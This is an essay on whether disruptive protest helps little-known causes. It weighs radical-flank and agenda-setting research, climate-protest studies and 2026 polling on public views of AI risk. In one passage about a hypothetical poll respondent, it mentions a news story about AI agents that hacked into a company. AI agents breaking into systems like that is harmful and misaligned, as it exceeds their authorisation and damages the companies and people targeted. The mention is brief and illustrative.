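# Radical protest for a little-known cause: attention, stigma and the case of AI risk

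## Radical flanks, agenda-setting and the two arguments

Disruptive protest is nonviolent action that interrupts other people's activity, such as sitting in a road to block traffic. Suppose someone who has never heard of a cause reads in the newspaper that its supporters blocked a road. She learns that the cause exists, that some people care enough about it to risk arrest, and that they made several hundred commuters late for work. She may start to think about the issue, but she may also see it as the concern of people she would rather avoid.

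Campaigners for little-known causes disagree about whether they should want people to read about radical protests. The disagreement matters to groups that campaign on AI risk, meaning the possibility of severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. Sociologists have studied how a movement's radicals affect its moderates, and communication researchers have studied how news coverage affects which issues people think are important. Both bodies of research started from issues the public already knew, so their findings need some adjustment before they can be applied to an unknown cause.

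### The radical flank effect

A radical flank is the part of a movement whose tactics or demands are more extreme than those of its other groups. The two don't always go together, since a group may block a road over a mild demand or petition for a drastic one. In 1975, the feminist writer Jo Freeman used the phrase for revolutionary women's groups that could make other feminists look respectable by comparison. The sociologist Herbert Haines later coined the term "radical flank effect" and applied it to the American civil rights movement in a 1984 article on the movement's funding and a 1988 book.

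*An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, Morgan's (1990) review of Haines's book, reports that Haines defined the radical flank effect as the helpful or harmful consequences of radicals' actions for moderates. The effect is positive when moderates gain money, access or concessions because the radicals are there, and negative when they lose them. People also use the term more broadly, for help or harm to the goals that both wings share.

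In *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*, Haines argued that growing radicalism added to the successes of the mainstream organisations. The popular view at the time was that black radicals had damaged the movement by provoking a white backlash. Haines's main measure was outside income, meaning money from individuals, churches, unions, foundations, companies and government. He ranked seven organisations from moderate to radical, from the National Urban League to the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), and followed their income from 1952 to 1970. The moderates' income generally rose from 1957, while the income of the two most radical groups, SNCC and the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE), generally fell after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped the moderates raise money.

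Morgan points out that 46 percent of Haines's income figures are estimates or missing. The gaps matter less than this percentage implies, because they come largely from CORE and the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, which would not disclose their full accounts, while the figures for the moderates are fairly complete. A harder problem is that income to the movement as a whole rose steeply in the 1960s. Donors may have turned to the moderates because the radicals alarmed them, or they may have given more to civil rights for other reasons and dropped the groups they disliked. The totals would look much the same in either case. Morgan also objects that the income series omits the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers, who are important to Haines's explanation of why whites came to prefer moderates.

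Haines's second measure was legislation. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 during what Haines saw as an unprecedented racial crisis, and both laws met old demands of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and the Urban League. He therefore counted them as positive flank effects, reasoning that officials who faced a choice between radical and moderate demands took the moderate ones.

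Researchers have proposed several ways radicals could help moderates. Grandy and Hiatt describe the positive effect as a contrast, in which radical tactics change how groups with milder tactics look. Moderates can also take advantage of a public dispute with radicals. Chenoweth and Schock (2017) cite work on the Texas women's movement, where internal conflict let moderates distance themselves from radicals and gain a hearing from political elites. A third possibility is that radicals create a crisis that officials try to end by making a deal with moderates. The negative effect arises when outsiders do not distinguish moderates from radicals, so an opponent can discredit the whole movement by pointing to its most disliked members.

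Radicals can make moderates look better by contrast only to people who know of the moderates. A white donor in 1965 knew what the NAACP was and could send it a cheque instead of SNCC. The newspaper reader in the opening example knows of no moderate group, because she had not heard of the cause until this morning, so Haines's evidence does not cover her first encounter with it. A positive flank effect could still occur later, if she comes across the moderates while she remembers the blockade, or it could work through officials and donors who know the field better than she does.

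### Agenda-setting and the Chapel Hill study

Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people think important. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (McCombs and Shaw, 1972) reported a first test of this idea, on voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign.

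McCombs and Shaw compared the issues that voters named with those that the news covered. Between 18 September and 6 October, interviewers asked 100 registered voters for the two or three main things that the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. McCombs and Shaw chose voters who had not yet firmly committed to a candidate, presuming that they would be the most open to campaign information. Coders sorted the political content of the nine outlets that supplied almost all of the town's campaign news: four newspapers from Durham and Raleigh, the *New York Times*, *Time*, *Newsweek*, and the evening news on NBC and CBS. They separated major items, such as a television report of 45 seconds or more, from minor ones.

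The lists matched almost perfectly. More voters named the issues that got more coverage, with a correlation of .967 for major items and .979 for minor items, where 1 is a perfect match. These figures are less decisive than they look. McCombs and Shaw break the issue coverage down into five named topics (foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights), and if the correlations run across those five, they rest on very few points. The match was also looser for some individual outlets, with a correlation for major items of .94 for the *Durham Morning Herald* but .63 for CBS. And because the comparison is between voters as a group and the media as a group, it doesn't show whether heavy readers of the news changed their minds more than light readers.

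McCombs and Shaw tested one rival explanation, that voters mainly take in news about the side they already favour. They compared the concerns of the 45 respondents who leaned towards a candidate with all the news and with news about their own party. The respondents' concerns matched all the news more closely in 18 of 24 comparisons.

The study could not settle the direction of influence, and McCombs and Shaw wrote that their correlations did not prove that agenda-setting occurs. Coverage may have shaped voters' concerns, editors may have covered what they knew their audience cared about, or events such as a war and a summer of unrest may have driven both. They replied to the second possibility that journalists and audiences usually have sharply different ideas of what is news, so a near-perfect match would be odd, and that none of the nine outlets originated in Chapel Hill. They replied to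 the third that voters had hardly any way of following national politics except through the news, so even what they heard from friends came mostly from it.

The answer on events is stronger for some issues than for others. People notice their taxes and the crime on their street without a newspaper, and in 1968 many knew somebody who had been drafted. The answer is much stronger for a cause that doesn't yet touch anybody's daily life, because the news may be the only source. But every topic in the study, such as the war in Vietnam, was already familiar to people in Chapel Hill. McCombs and Shaw measured issue salience, which is how important people think an issue is compared with others. Familiarity, which is how much people have heard and know about an issue, is separate, and a blockade for an unknown cause has to raise familiarity first. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw,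 2004) describes how later work widened from the importance of issues to the features of an issue that coverage brings to mind.

### The attention argument

People who favour disruption for a little-known cause join these ideas together. The Climate Emergency Fund's *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* is a fairly pure example, though the fund pays for climate protest and has an interest in the conclusion. It treats public attention to an issue as a necessary condition of any change in policy on it. Spelled out for an unfamiliar cause, the attention argument has four premises:

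1. The cause stalls because few people think about it.
2. Disruption wins coverage that quieter action does not.
3. Coverage makes people rate the issue as more important.
4. Worse opinion of the cause does not cancel the gain.

If all four hold, disruption helps.

Premise 1 is only one possible explanation for why a cause stalls. A cause can also stall because its remedy is expensive, because a strong industry opposes it, or because the people who do know about it find the case weak. More attention would not obviously help with any of these. The Climate Emergency Fund supports its diagnosis by arguing that politicians can handle only a few issues at a time. It says that most policy moves in small steps out of public view, and that larger shifts come when the media, public opinion and advocates reinforce one another until politicians have to deal with the matter. On this account, majority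 support is useful but not required, whereas politicians never take up an issue that nobody thinks about.

The second premise is that newspapers give a blockade more coverage than they would have given a march, a petition or an expert report that took the same effort. That coverage also has to discuss the issue, so a story about traffic that mentions the protesters' demand only in its last line does little to support the premise.

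Premise 3 stretches the agenda-setting hypothesis in two ways. The hypothesis is about how people rank issues they already know, while premise 3 applies it to an issue they have not heard of. A reader can learn that an issue exists without coming to think that it matters. The hypothesis was also based on steady coverage of a presidential campaign, whereas a protest may bring two days of news about a blocked road.

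Premise 4 is easy to overlook because it sounds like a formality. It requires only that the losses be smaller than the gains, so it can hold even if the public dislikes the protesters and some people turn against the cause. This comparison presupposes some way of weighing the two.

Scholars commonly divide policy-making into setting the agenda, specifying the content of a law, passing it and carrying it out. Even if the attention argument is sound, it shows only how a cause gets onto the agenda. What happens afterwards depends partly on what people think of the cause, and critics of disruption base their argument on this.

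### The stigma argument

The stigma argument also has four premises:

1. Disruption is the first thing that many people learn about the cause.
2. Their dislike of the protesters spreads to the cause.
3. The impression lasts.
4. Later persuasion therefore becomes harder.

If these hold, disruption harms the cause, and it does so most where the public knows least.

The first premise is closely tied to the second premise of the attention argument. The more coverage a blockade gets compared with quieter action, the more people will first hear of the cause through the blockade. Campaigners who get that coverage run this risk unless quieter supporters have already reached the audience.

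According to premise 2, dislike of the protesters carries over to their cause. A reader could in principle keep the two apart, since disliking someone who makes you late is not yet a view about what he wants. One proposed explanation for the transfer is that the reader sees the protesters as unlike herself, so she does not identify with them or want to be on their side. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff designed experiments around this idea. As Stanford Graduate School of Business reports it, their definition of extreme protest includes actions that people view as "harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both", so a peaceful sit-down on a motorway can qualify even if nobody gets hurt. Other supporters of the cause may gain if the reader contrasts them with the protesters, as in the positive flank effect, but they lose if she lumps them all together, as in the stigma argument.

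The argument depends most on its third premise. Annoyance that fades within a fortnight would do a cause very little harm, and by then the reader might remember the issue but not who raised it. Premise 4 follows only if the protest has a lasting effect, such as a habit of reading later news about the cause as more news about the protesters.

### Where the arguments meet

Separating attention from evaluation resolves much of the apparent conflict. A newspaper reader can come to think that an issue deserves the government's time and also think worse of the people who raised it. Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, describes an "activist's dilemma" in which disruption can draw public and political attention but also polarise opinion or reduce support.

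In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 100 have heard of a cause, and 60 of them favour it while 40 oppose it. After a blockade, 500 have heard of it, with 200 in favour and 300 against. Support among people who know of the cause has fallen from 60 to 40 percent, as one would expect from the stigma argument. But the number of supporters has more than tripled, and five times as many people now know of the cause.

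Only the fourth premise of the attention argument is in dispute here, and the figures do not settle it. Whether the worse opinion "cancels" the gain depends on what the cause needs. A group that needs volunteers and donations has 140 more people to ask, but one that needs to win a referendum next month has gone from a narrow lead among the few people who had a view to a clear deficit among the many who now have one.

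Whether the blockade helped also depends on what would have happened without it. Defenders of disruption tend to compare it with silence, in which case the town would still have 60 supporters and the protest added 140. Critics tend to assume that the same people would have heard of the cause anyway, a little later and from someone they trusted. If that introduction would have produced 300 supporters among the 500, the blockade left the cause with 100 fewer supporters than it would otherwise have had. Two people can therefore agree on every effect of a protest but disagree about whether it helped, because they have different views of how soon the public would have heard of the cause by another route.

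## What it means for an issue to be little known

The number of people who already know of a cause partly determines how soon the public would have heard of it by means other than protest. Pollsters can ask about this in several ways, and their results for AI in the autumn of 2026 ranged from 1 percent to 62 percent. The questions measured different things, which campaigners often treat as the same when they call an issue "low salience".

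### Five things to measure

Awareness of an issue means having heard of it. Pollsters usually ask people how much they have heard or read about the issue, but some may exaggerate to avoid looking uninformed. Pollsters can check for this by also asking about an invented issue and counting how many people claim to know it. Internet search records avoid the problem, but they only cover people who were curious enough to search.

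Knowledge is what people can correctly say about the issue. Researchers test it with quiz questions or by asking people to explain the issue in their own words. Someone who has heard of AI risk but thinks it refers only to job losses is aware of the issue without knowing much about it. Awareness and knowledge together make up familiarity.

Concern is how worried people say they are when an interviewer raises the issue. It requires very little familiarity, since a person who first hears of a danger in the question can still find it alarming.

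Issue salience is comparative, but not every measure of it requires people to compare issues. Under the strictest measures, people name the top problem or choose one from a list. Under a looser measure, they say how important each issue is, one at a time, without having to choose between them.

Attitude strength is how firmly people hold a view. Researchers can measure it by asking people how certain they are, giving them an easy way to say "not sure", presenting a counterargument, or interviewing the same people again some months later. An unchanged percentage in two separate polls does not show that the view is strong, because many people may have changed their minds in each direction.

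The attention argument's first premise is mostly about salience, while the stigma argument's is about familiarity. An issue can be low on one and high on the other.

### How far the polls on AI diverge

Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the "most important problem facing this country today" (Fox 29, *Here's what most Americans say the country's top problem is*). Respondents answer without a list and may name more than one problem. The category closest to AI, "Advancement of computers/technology", drew 1 percent in August and September 2026 and less than 0.5 percent from May to July (Gallup, *Most Important Problem*, 2026). This is weak evidence of a rise, because rounding can turn a few extra respondents into a whole point, and the category had also drawn 1 percent in December 2025 and April 2026. It may also miss some people who are worried about AI, since a complaint that AI is taking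 jobs could be counted under unemployment.

Few voters pick AI as the most important issue even when a poll lists it, which gives little support to the idea that they care about it but don't think of it on the spot. In July, Puck (2026) asked voters to pick the biggest issue from a list that included AI. Two percent chose AI and another 2 percent put it second, compared with 29 percent and 16 percent for the cost of living. In Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), from May, 1 percent of likely voters in contested districts chose AI as the top priority for Congress. AP-NORC (2025) let people name up to five problems for the government to work on, without a list, and AI was not among the ten most common answers, though that poll came before the events of 2026.

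Far more people call AI important when a poll lists it and lets them choose as many issues as they like. Pew Research Center (2026) found in October that 44 percent of registered voters called AI very important to their vote in the midterm elections, which put it 11th of 16 issues. In an AP-NORC poll from the same month, reported in EconoTimes's *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), 35 percent of adults counted AI among the most important issues for their vote.

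Other issues shrink in the same way when people have to name a top problem:

| Issue | Very important to vote, Pew Research Center, October 2026 | Named as a top problem, Gallup, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The economy | 84% | 31% (all economic problems) |
| Healthcare | 68% | 3% |
| Immigration | 59% | 10% |
| Abortion | 46% | 1% |
| Gun policy | 45% | under 0.5% |
| Artificial intelligence | 44% | 1% (computers and technology) |
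| Environment and climate | 41% | 1% |

Pew interviewed registered voters and Gallup adults in general, so the columns are not strictly comparable, but the difference in samples could hardly explain gaps this large. Americans have argued about abortion and guns for decades, and almost everyone knows about them, yet both issues score about as low as AI in Gallup's question. A score of 1 percent therefore means that few people put an issue first, and we can't infer from it whether the issue is little known.

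In CNN's 2026 voter poll, 23 percent of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote, and a further 33 percent called them a major factor. CBS News reported in *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) that AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters. These findings may not be independent. In 2025, one research company ran a single voter poll for both networks and four other news organisations (CBS News, 2025). If they kept that arrangement in 2026, both figures come from the same interviews.

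Opposition to data centres is partly about something other than AI. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey that asked 1,000 adults to explain their opposition to data centres in their own words. Environmental damage came up in 28 percent of answers, quality of life in 15 percent and utility costs in 10 percent. Only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. The two subjects are connected, since CBS News found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good tended to oppose a data centre in their community. But a vote against a data centre is poor evidence of worry about losing control of AI, because the voter may object to its noise or water use.

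The highest of the four figures comes from the question closest to AI risk. In Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, from October 2026, 62 percent of registered voters said that AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, about the same share as in August 2025. Voters did not have to compare AI with other problems, and even someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can honestly agree that this "could" happen. People can also be concerned about a risk they consider unlikely. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 60 percent of people express concern about loss of control in various polls, and also that the public considers catastrophic risks from AI unlikely.

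Suppose a hospital billing clerk in Ohio takes all four polls in one week. Gallup asks her to name the country's most important problem, and she says the cost of living, because she has just paid for her groceries. Pew reads her a list of issues. She calls ten of them very important, and AI is among them because her employer is trying out software that does part of her job. CNN asks about AI and data centres, and she calls them a major factor, thinking of the data centre a developer wants to build near her house. Reuters asks whether AI could get out of control, and she says yes, remembering a story about AI agents that hacked into a company.

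Her answers are consistent. The other three figures include her, each for a different reason, but Gallup's 1 percent does not. Only her last answer concerns AI risk in the sense that matters to the protesters.

### How firmly people hold their views

The share of people who are undecided about AI depends heavily on how easy a poll makes it to say so. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 2026, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 39 percent said AI was having a negative impact on society and 11 percent a positive one. The other half were unsure or did not answer. An NBC News poll that The Washington Times (2026) covered in March found 46 percent of voters negative about AI, 26 percent positive and 28 percent neither. In Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, from April, 54 percent were unfavourable, 43 percent favourable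 and 3 percent neither. The questions differ in wording, but many of the people who chose a side for Fox News would probably have chosen neither if the poll had made that easy.

A personal stake in an issue is another sign of a strong opinion, but many voters don't see one in AI. In the same Fox News poll, 43 percent said that AI made no difference in their own lives. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that US adults see both risks and benefits in AI, much as they did in 2022. People who see both may be easier to persuade than people who see only one.

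A Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023 offers limited evidence of how strongly people hold their views on loss of control. It found that 61 percent agreed AI could threaten humanity. Raw Story's fuller version of the story reported that 32 percent of evangelical Christians strongly agreed, as did 24 percent of other Christians. Even in the more worried group, then, much of the agreement was probably mild. These figures don't test the strength of opinion directly, as re-interviewing the same people would, but they suggest that the 62 percent of 2026 includes many people whose view could still change after a vivid first encounter with the issue's campaigners. The stigma argument may therefore still apply to some extent even where most people have heard of the risk.

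### Familiar with what?

A protest about AI risk presents people with several things at once, and they may know some of them much better than others.

AI itself is now familiar. Fox News found in December 2025 that 48 percent of voters used it at least monthly, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that Americans were using it more while their opinion of it got worse.

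It is harder to tell how well known the risk of losing control of AI is, because most polls on it measure concern rather than awareness. An AP-NORC poll from October 2026, reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, found that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. A person could give that answer without having heard of the idea before. Search data suggest that the risk was little known, at least until late 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low, despite a much-publicised expert statement on the danger and an open letter calling for a pause. They work on mobilising the public and argue for talking about jobs and children instead, so this finding suits their case. The low numbers may also mean only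 that people had heard the claim and were not curious about it.

It seems that most Americans now recognise the idea that AI might escape human control, some of them from films, but that far fewer could explain why researchers take it seriously. A quiz on the content of the warnings would test this better than another question about how worried people are.

The demand to slow AI down has become widely known. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026, 69 percent said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. Support for the idea predates that news. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported a July 2023 YouGov survey for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution, in which 72 percent of voters preferred to slow AI development and 8 percent to speed it up. In September 2026, 55 percent of adults told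 Reuters/Ipsos that slowing down would be good and 13 percent that it would be bad. These figures do not necessarily show a fall in support, because voters in 2023 said which direction they preferred, while adults in 2026 judged one policy, and nearly a third of them were unsure or did not answer.

Protesters often ask for something more specific than a slowdown, such as a halt to the training of more powerful systems. People who like the general idea may know little about such a halt or may balk at it. Support varies greatly with such details. EconoTimes reports that 86 percent of adults in a Quinnipiac poll of September 2026 backed independent safety standards even if these slowed development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month, 55 percent said a slowdown would be good.

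The protest groups are probably the least familiar of all. These figures don't show how many people could name one. The 69 percent who followed the calls for a slowdown were following news about companies, and they could have read all of it without learning that anyone had been arrested outside an AI company's office.

### What changed between 2023 and late 2026

Concern about the worst outcomes barely changed, from 61 percent in Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) to 62 percent in October 2026. The two polls worded their questions differently, and the first surveyed adults while the second surveyed registered voters, but the results give no sign of a large shift. Only a very small share of the public came to consider AI a top problem.

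The growth was in people's exposure to AI and the debate about it. By late 2026, many people used AI, had followed news about its dangers, and lived where it had come up in a local dispute or an election. It is hard to measure how much of this is new, because pollsters in 2023 asked people whether they were worried and whether they wanted rules, not how much they had heard.

The attention argument's premise that few people think about the issue still holds in one sense, because AI rarely comes first when people have to choose between issues. The stigma argument's starting point has become less accurate. Someone stuck behind a blockade in late 2026 has very likely heard of AI already, and has probably heard that it might be dangerous. But she may well be encountering the group, and perhaps its demand, for the first time, so a bad first impression would most easily form about those.

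## Whether disruption raises public attention

According to the attention argument, a blockade gets news coverage that quieter action does not, and the coverage makes people rate the issue as more important. Researchers have mostly tested these claims separately, using newspaper and television archives for the first and surveys for the second. Nearly all the survey evidence concerns climate change, which people already knew about, so it is an imperfect guide to causes they have never heard of.

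### From the street to the news

A protest can get heavy news coverage for a day without leading journalists to write more about its issue. In *Street demonstrations and the media agenda*, Jennings and Saunders therefore counted articles about the issue instead of articles about the protest. For 48 demonstrations in nine European countries between 2009 and 2013, they searched four national newspapers in each country for terms such as "climate change" and "green jobs". They counted the articles week by week, from 12 weeks before each demonstration to four weeks after it. The list of demonstrations came from fieldwork, not from news reports, so it could include events that journalists had ignored.

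Coverage of the issue rose after the average demonstration and soon fell again. Jennings and Saunders's estimates imply about 50 extra articles across the four newspapers in the first week afterwards, 28 in the second and 5 in the third. Larger demonstrations produced a larger rise, which also faded over a few weeks, but each additional article in the week of the event required roughly 5,000 more marchers. Aggressive behaviour by police or protesters, which the fieldworkers rated on the day, brought extra coverage that week, but for about two weeks afterwards the issue got less coverage than it would otherwise have had.

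Other events can easily outweigh these effects. After a Dutch climate demonstration in 2010, articles on climate change fell from 34 in the week of the event to 14 four weeks later, even though the organisers had timed it to coincide with a United Nations climate conference. After a May Day march in Barcelona the same year, articles on social justice rose from 99 to 178, but Spain was in an economic crisis, which may explain more of the rise than the march does.

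The aggression result also may not apply to disruptive protest, because people who sit quietly in a road may not be aggressive. Jennings and Saunders left out demonstrations that had fewer than 500 people or lasted more than a day, which excludes a ten-person roadblock and a week-long occupation. They therefore show how coverage varied with the size and aggression of marches, but not whether a blockade gets more coverage than a march.

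Wouters and Lefevere (2023), in *Making their Mark?*, recorded disruption directly. They collected 1,277 television news reports on protests in Brussels between 2003 and 2019. They then tracked the share of all news items that dealt with each protest's issue, from four weeks before the protest to four weeks after, and sorted the protests by what happened to that share:

| Coverage of the issue | Share of reports | Height of the rise | Disruptive protests in this group |
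|---|---|---|---|
| No rise after the protest | 39% | none | 15% |
| Rose after the protest, for one week | 25% | under 2 points | 19% |
| Rose after the protest, for longer | 7% | about 4 points | 29% |
| Was already rising, and stayed up for one week | 11% | about 4 points | 27% |
| Was already rising, and stayed up for longer | 18% | about 10 points | 28% |

About a third of the protests came before any rise in coverage, so a protest can apparently start one. But most of these rises were small and lasted a week, and trade unions, which are unusually powerful in Belgium, organised many of the protests that preceded them. The largest rises came when journalists were already turning to the issue.

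When Wouters and Lefevere looked only at features of the protests, disruption added about one percentage point to the issue's share of the news in the following week. When they also accounted for whether coverage was already rising and whether a sudden, widely noticed event such as a terrorist attack had prompted the protest, the estimate fell to half a point and was no longer distinguishable from zero. In that analysis, rising coverage added more than 3 points and a prompting event added about 8. This is discouraging for a little-known cause, which has less coverage to build on.

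However, the Belgian study included only protests that had made the evening news. Blocking a road may help mainly by getting a camera crew to turn up, and the study could not detect that effect because it left out protests that no crew attended. Disruption could therefore greatly increase a protest's chance of getting onto the news, even if it makes very little difference to what happens afterwards.

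*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) found that British newspapers named Just Stop Oil, a small group that blocked roads and interrupted sports events, in considerably more articles than Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth or Extinction Rebellion between March 2022 and March 2025. In April 2023, Extinction Rebellion held a peaceful march in London with at least a hundred times as many people as Just Stop Oil's largest protest, but Just Stop Oil still got more mentions that month. Disruptive climate protests also drew more engagement on social media but deepened polarisation, according to the University of Hamburg's *Study of the Month* (2025).

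These figures strongly suggest that disruption gets a group more coverage for each person who takes part. The evidence that it gets the issue more coverage is weaker. The most common subject labels on articles about Just Stop Oil were civil unrest and crime, and only about 14 percent of the articles mentioned oil and gas licences, the subject of the group's main demand.

### Comparing people just before and just after a protest

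Once a protest is in the news, researchers can use an event study to look for its effect on the public. Suppose a research institute interviews several hundred people a day throughout the year, and activists block a road on 10 June. Researchers compare people interviewed in the days before the blockade with people interviewed in the days after. Nobody chose an interview date with the blockade in mind, so the two groups should be alike except that the second had a chance to hear about it.

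Other news is the most serious source of bias. If the government approves a coal mine on 8 June, the decision may both worry the public and prompt activists to block a road, so concern might have risen that week without the protest. People who answer early may also differ from those the interviewers reach later, though researchers can check this by comparing age, education and income. If activists announce a blockade in advance, the announcement may influence the "before" group too, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

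Comparing places that had a protest with places that didn't removes the effect of national news. But if people all over the country see the blockade on television, the comparison also removes some of the blockade's effect. This is a particular problem for testing the attention argument, which is mostly about people who hear of a protest through the news.

Streyczek (2025), in *Disruptive Activism and Environmental Policy Support*, applied the method to Last Generation, a German climate group that blocked roads and sprayed public structures with orange paint. A database of news reports listed 619 of its protests in 2022 and 2023. Streyczek could use only 29 of them, because his survey data ended in 2022 and he needed protests with no other protest in the same area in the two weeks before or after. He compared the change in answers among the 1,068 respondents who lived near these protests with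 the change among people in areas without a protest.

The share who worried "much" about the climate rose by 3.2 percentage points after a protest, with a standard error of 4.6. Worry about environmental protection rose by 2.7 points and support for the Green Party by 1.3, also with large standard errors. None of these results is statistically significant, and the data on climate worry are compatible with anything from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 12.

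Streyczek also found a brief rise in Green support and environmental worry just before the protests. Last Generation usually kept its blockades secret beforehand to slow the police, so people could hardly have been responding to them. The rise in Green support came from people who read the news every day. Streyczek suggests that environmental news both changed some people's views and prompted activists to protest. A researcher who compared only the day before a blockade with the days after it might have concluded that the blockade made people less worried.

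Last Generation may have attracted national attention despite these results. Streyczek subtracted changes common to the whole country, so a blockade that raised concern equally in Munich and Hamburg would have shown no effect. He also measured worry and party support, not how people ranked climate change against other issues.

Streyczek cites Gethin and Pons (2024), who found that most major protests in recent American history failed to shift public opinion, probably because they got too little media coverage. If that explanation is right, disruption might help by attracting more coverage. But a peaceful campaign can also get noticed. Streyczek describes research in Germany that linked higher participation in the Fridays for Future school strikes with higher vote shares for the Green Party. One reason the researchers gave was that the Greens and environmental topics appeared in the media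 more.

### Extinction Rebellion in London

In April 2019, Extinction Rebellion blocked five road junctions in central London for ten days. Kenward and Brick (2024), in *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom*, surveyed the same people before the protest (832 respondents), during it (540) and three to six weeks afterwards (442). The panel shows how individuals changed, but without a comparison group it cannot separate the protest's effects from those of other news.

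Kenward and Brick therefore added an experiment. Within the first 31 hours of the protest, they randomly assigned 1,441 other people to watch a BBC report on it, read a *Daily Mail* article about it, watch a video by Extinction Rebellion or watch an unrelated clip about Shakespeare's house. They excluded people who already knew more than a moderate amount about Extinction Rebellion because they wanted to observe a first encounter with the group.

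The protest quickly made Extinction Rebellion much better known. The share of the panel who had heard of the group rose from 9 percent before the protest to 48 percent during it and 50 percent afterwards. Concern about the environment rose much less, by 0.06 of a standard deviation during the protest and 0.16 by the final interview, both below the 0.2 that researchers usually call a small effect.

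It is unclear how much of this small rise came from the protest. Concern did not rise detectably more among people who learned of Extinction Rebellion during the protest than among those who did not. This comparison is only a rough test, though, because someone could have followed the news about blocked roads without remembering the group's name. In the experiment, none of the three reports raised concern either. Kenward and Brick acknowledge other possible causes of the rise, including the school strikes and a widely watched David Attenborough documentary.

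The public's ranking of issues changed much more than its level of concern. Kenward and Brick cite separate polls in which the share of people who put the environment among the country's three most important issues rose from about 17 percent just before the protest to about 27 percent afterwards. They think the protest was mainly responsible, because the rise coincided with it and not with a prominent school strike. That is plausible, but the polls had no comparison group, and the documentary may have contributed.

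Kenward took part in the protest, and Extinction Rebellion commissioned the data collection. He and Brick registered their main hypotheses before testing them and reported many results that went against their predictions, which makes the conflict of interest less worrying. Almost half the panel dropped out by the final interview. The study compared each person's later answers with their own earlier ones, so the dropouts could not create a false rise just by changing the mix of people, but they may have reacted differently from those who stayed.

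An earlier survey study of Extinction Rebellion by Kountouris and Williams (2023) does little to resolve the uncertainty, because other researchers summarise it differently. Kenward and Brick report that opposition to national climate measures fell around the time of the London protest, whereas Streyczek says the study found no effects of street blockades.

### What happens when people read about a disruption

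Survey experiments separate the effect of a protest from that of other news by choosing at random who reads about the protest. The political scientist Clara Vandeweerdt studied two real disruptions this way, a motorway blockade in Denmark and an interruption of a televised snooker match in the United Kingdom. Some participants read a news article about one of the protests and others read nothing. All participants answered an open question about the most important political issues and then specific questions about the climate.

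*The Paradox of Climate Protest* (University of Copenhagen, 2025) reports on a motorway blockade by Danish activists who opposed building new motorways. People who read an article about the blockade mentioned climate change more often, but they also became more supportive of new motorways. Their general concern about climate change and their willingness to act on it stayed the same. Vandeweerdt considers the gain in attention much larger than the loss of support, though a campaign to stop one motorway might reasonably care more about the loss.

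The university gives the gain in mentions as "10 to 19 percent", which could mean percent or percentage points. If 20 percent of people named climate change without reading an article, a 10 percent increase would bring the figure to 22 percent, but an increase of 10 percentage points would bring it to 30 percent. Vandeweerdt says that "10-15% extra people" mentioned the climate, which sounds like percentage points but could mean either (University of Copenhagen, *Clara Vandeweerdt*, 2024).

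With only two protests, the results could depend on something specific to motorways or snooker. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, a post by Vandeweerdt and a collaborator, gives preliminary results from a later British trial that covered far more protests. The researchers gathered every mainstream news article about a disruptive environmental protest over two years and drew 100 at random, giving articles with more readers a higher chance of selection. They compared 2,573 people who had each read one article with 649 who had read none.

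Mentions of the environment as one of the country's top problems "increased by 13%" from a starting level of 13 percent. This almost certainly means 13 percentage points, which would double the figure to about 26 percent. A 13 percent relative increase would be less than two points, well within the margin of error for groups of this size, but the post lists the result as outside that margin.

Support for a set of environmental policies rose by 3 points, from 47 percent, while the share of people who saw themselves as environmentalists fell by 5 points, from 54 percent. The policy result is less certain, because a simple comparison of these groups has a margin of error of about four points, so the 3-point rise must depend on a more sensitive analysis. If the rise is real, it could still be consistent with the Danish backlash, because the British survey asked about policies such as phasing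 out new petrol and diesel cars, whether or not the protesters in the article had demanded them. Reading about a protest might raise support for climate policy in general while lowering support for the measure the protesters want.

The British trial also found no measurable effect on concern about climate change, which fits the Danish result. However, Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes research suggesting that extreme protests may increase concern about climate change while turning people against the protesters. *Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025) reports an experiment on obstructive protests in which participants disliked the tactics but did not become significantly less supportive of the activists' goals. The evidence that reading about disruption makes people think about climate change is more consistent than the evidence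 that it changes their views.

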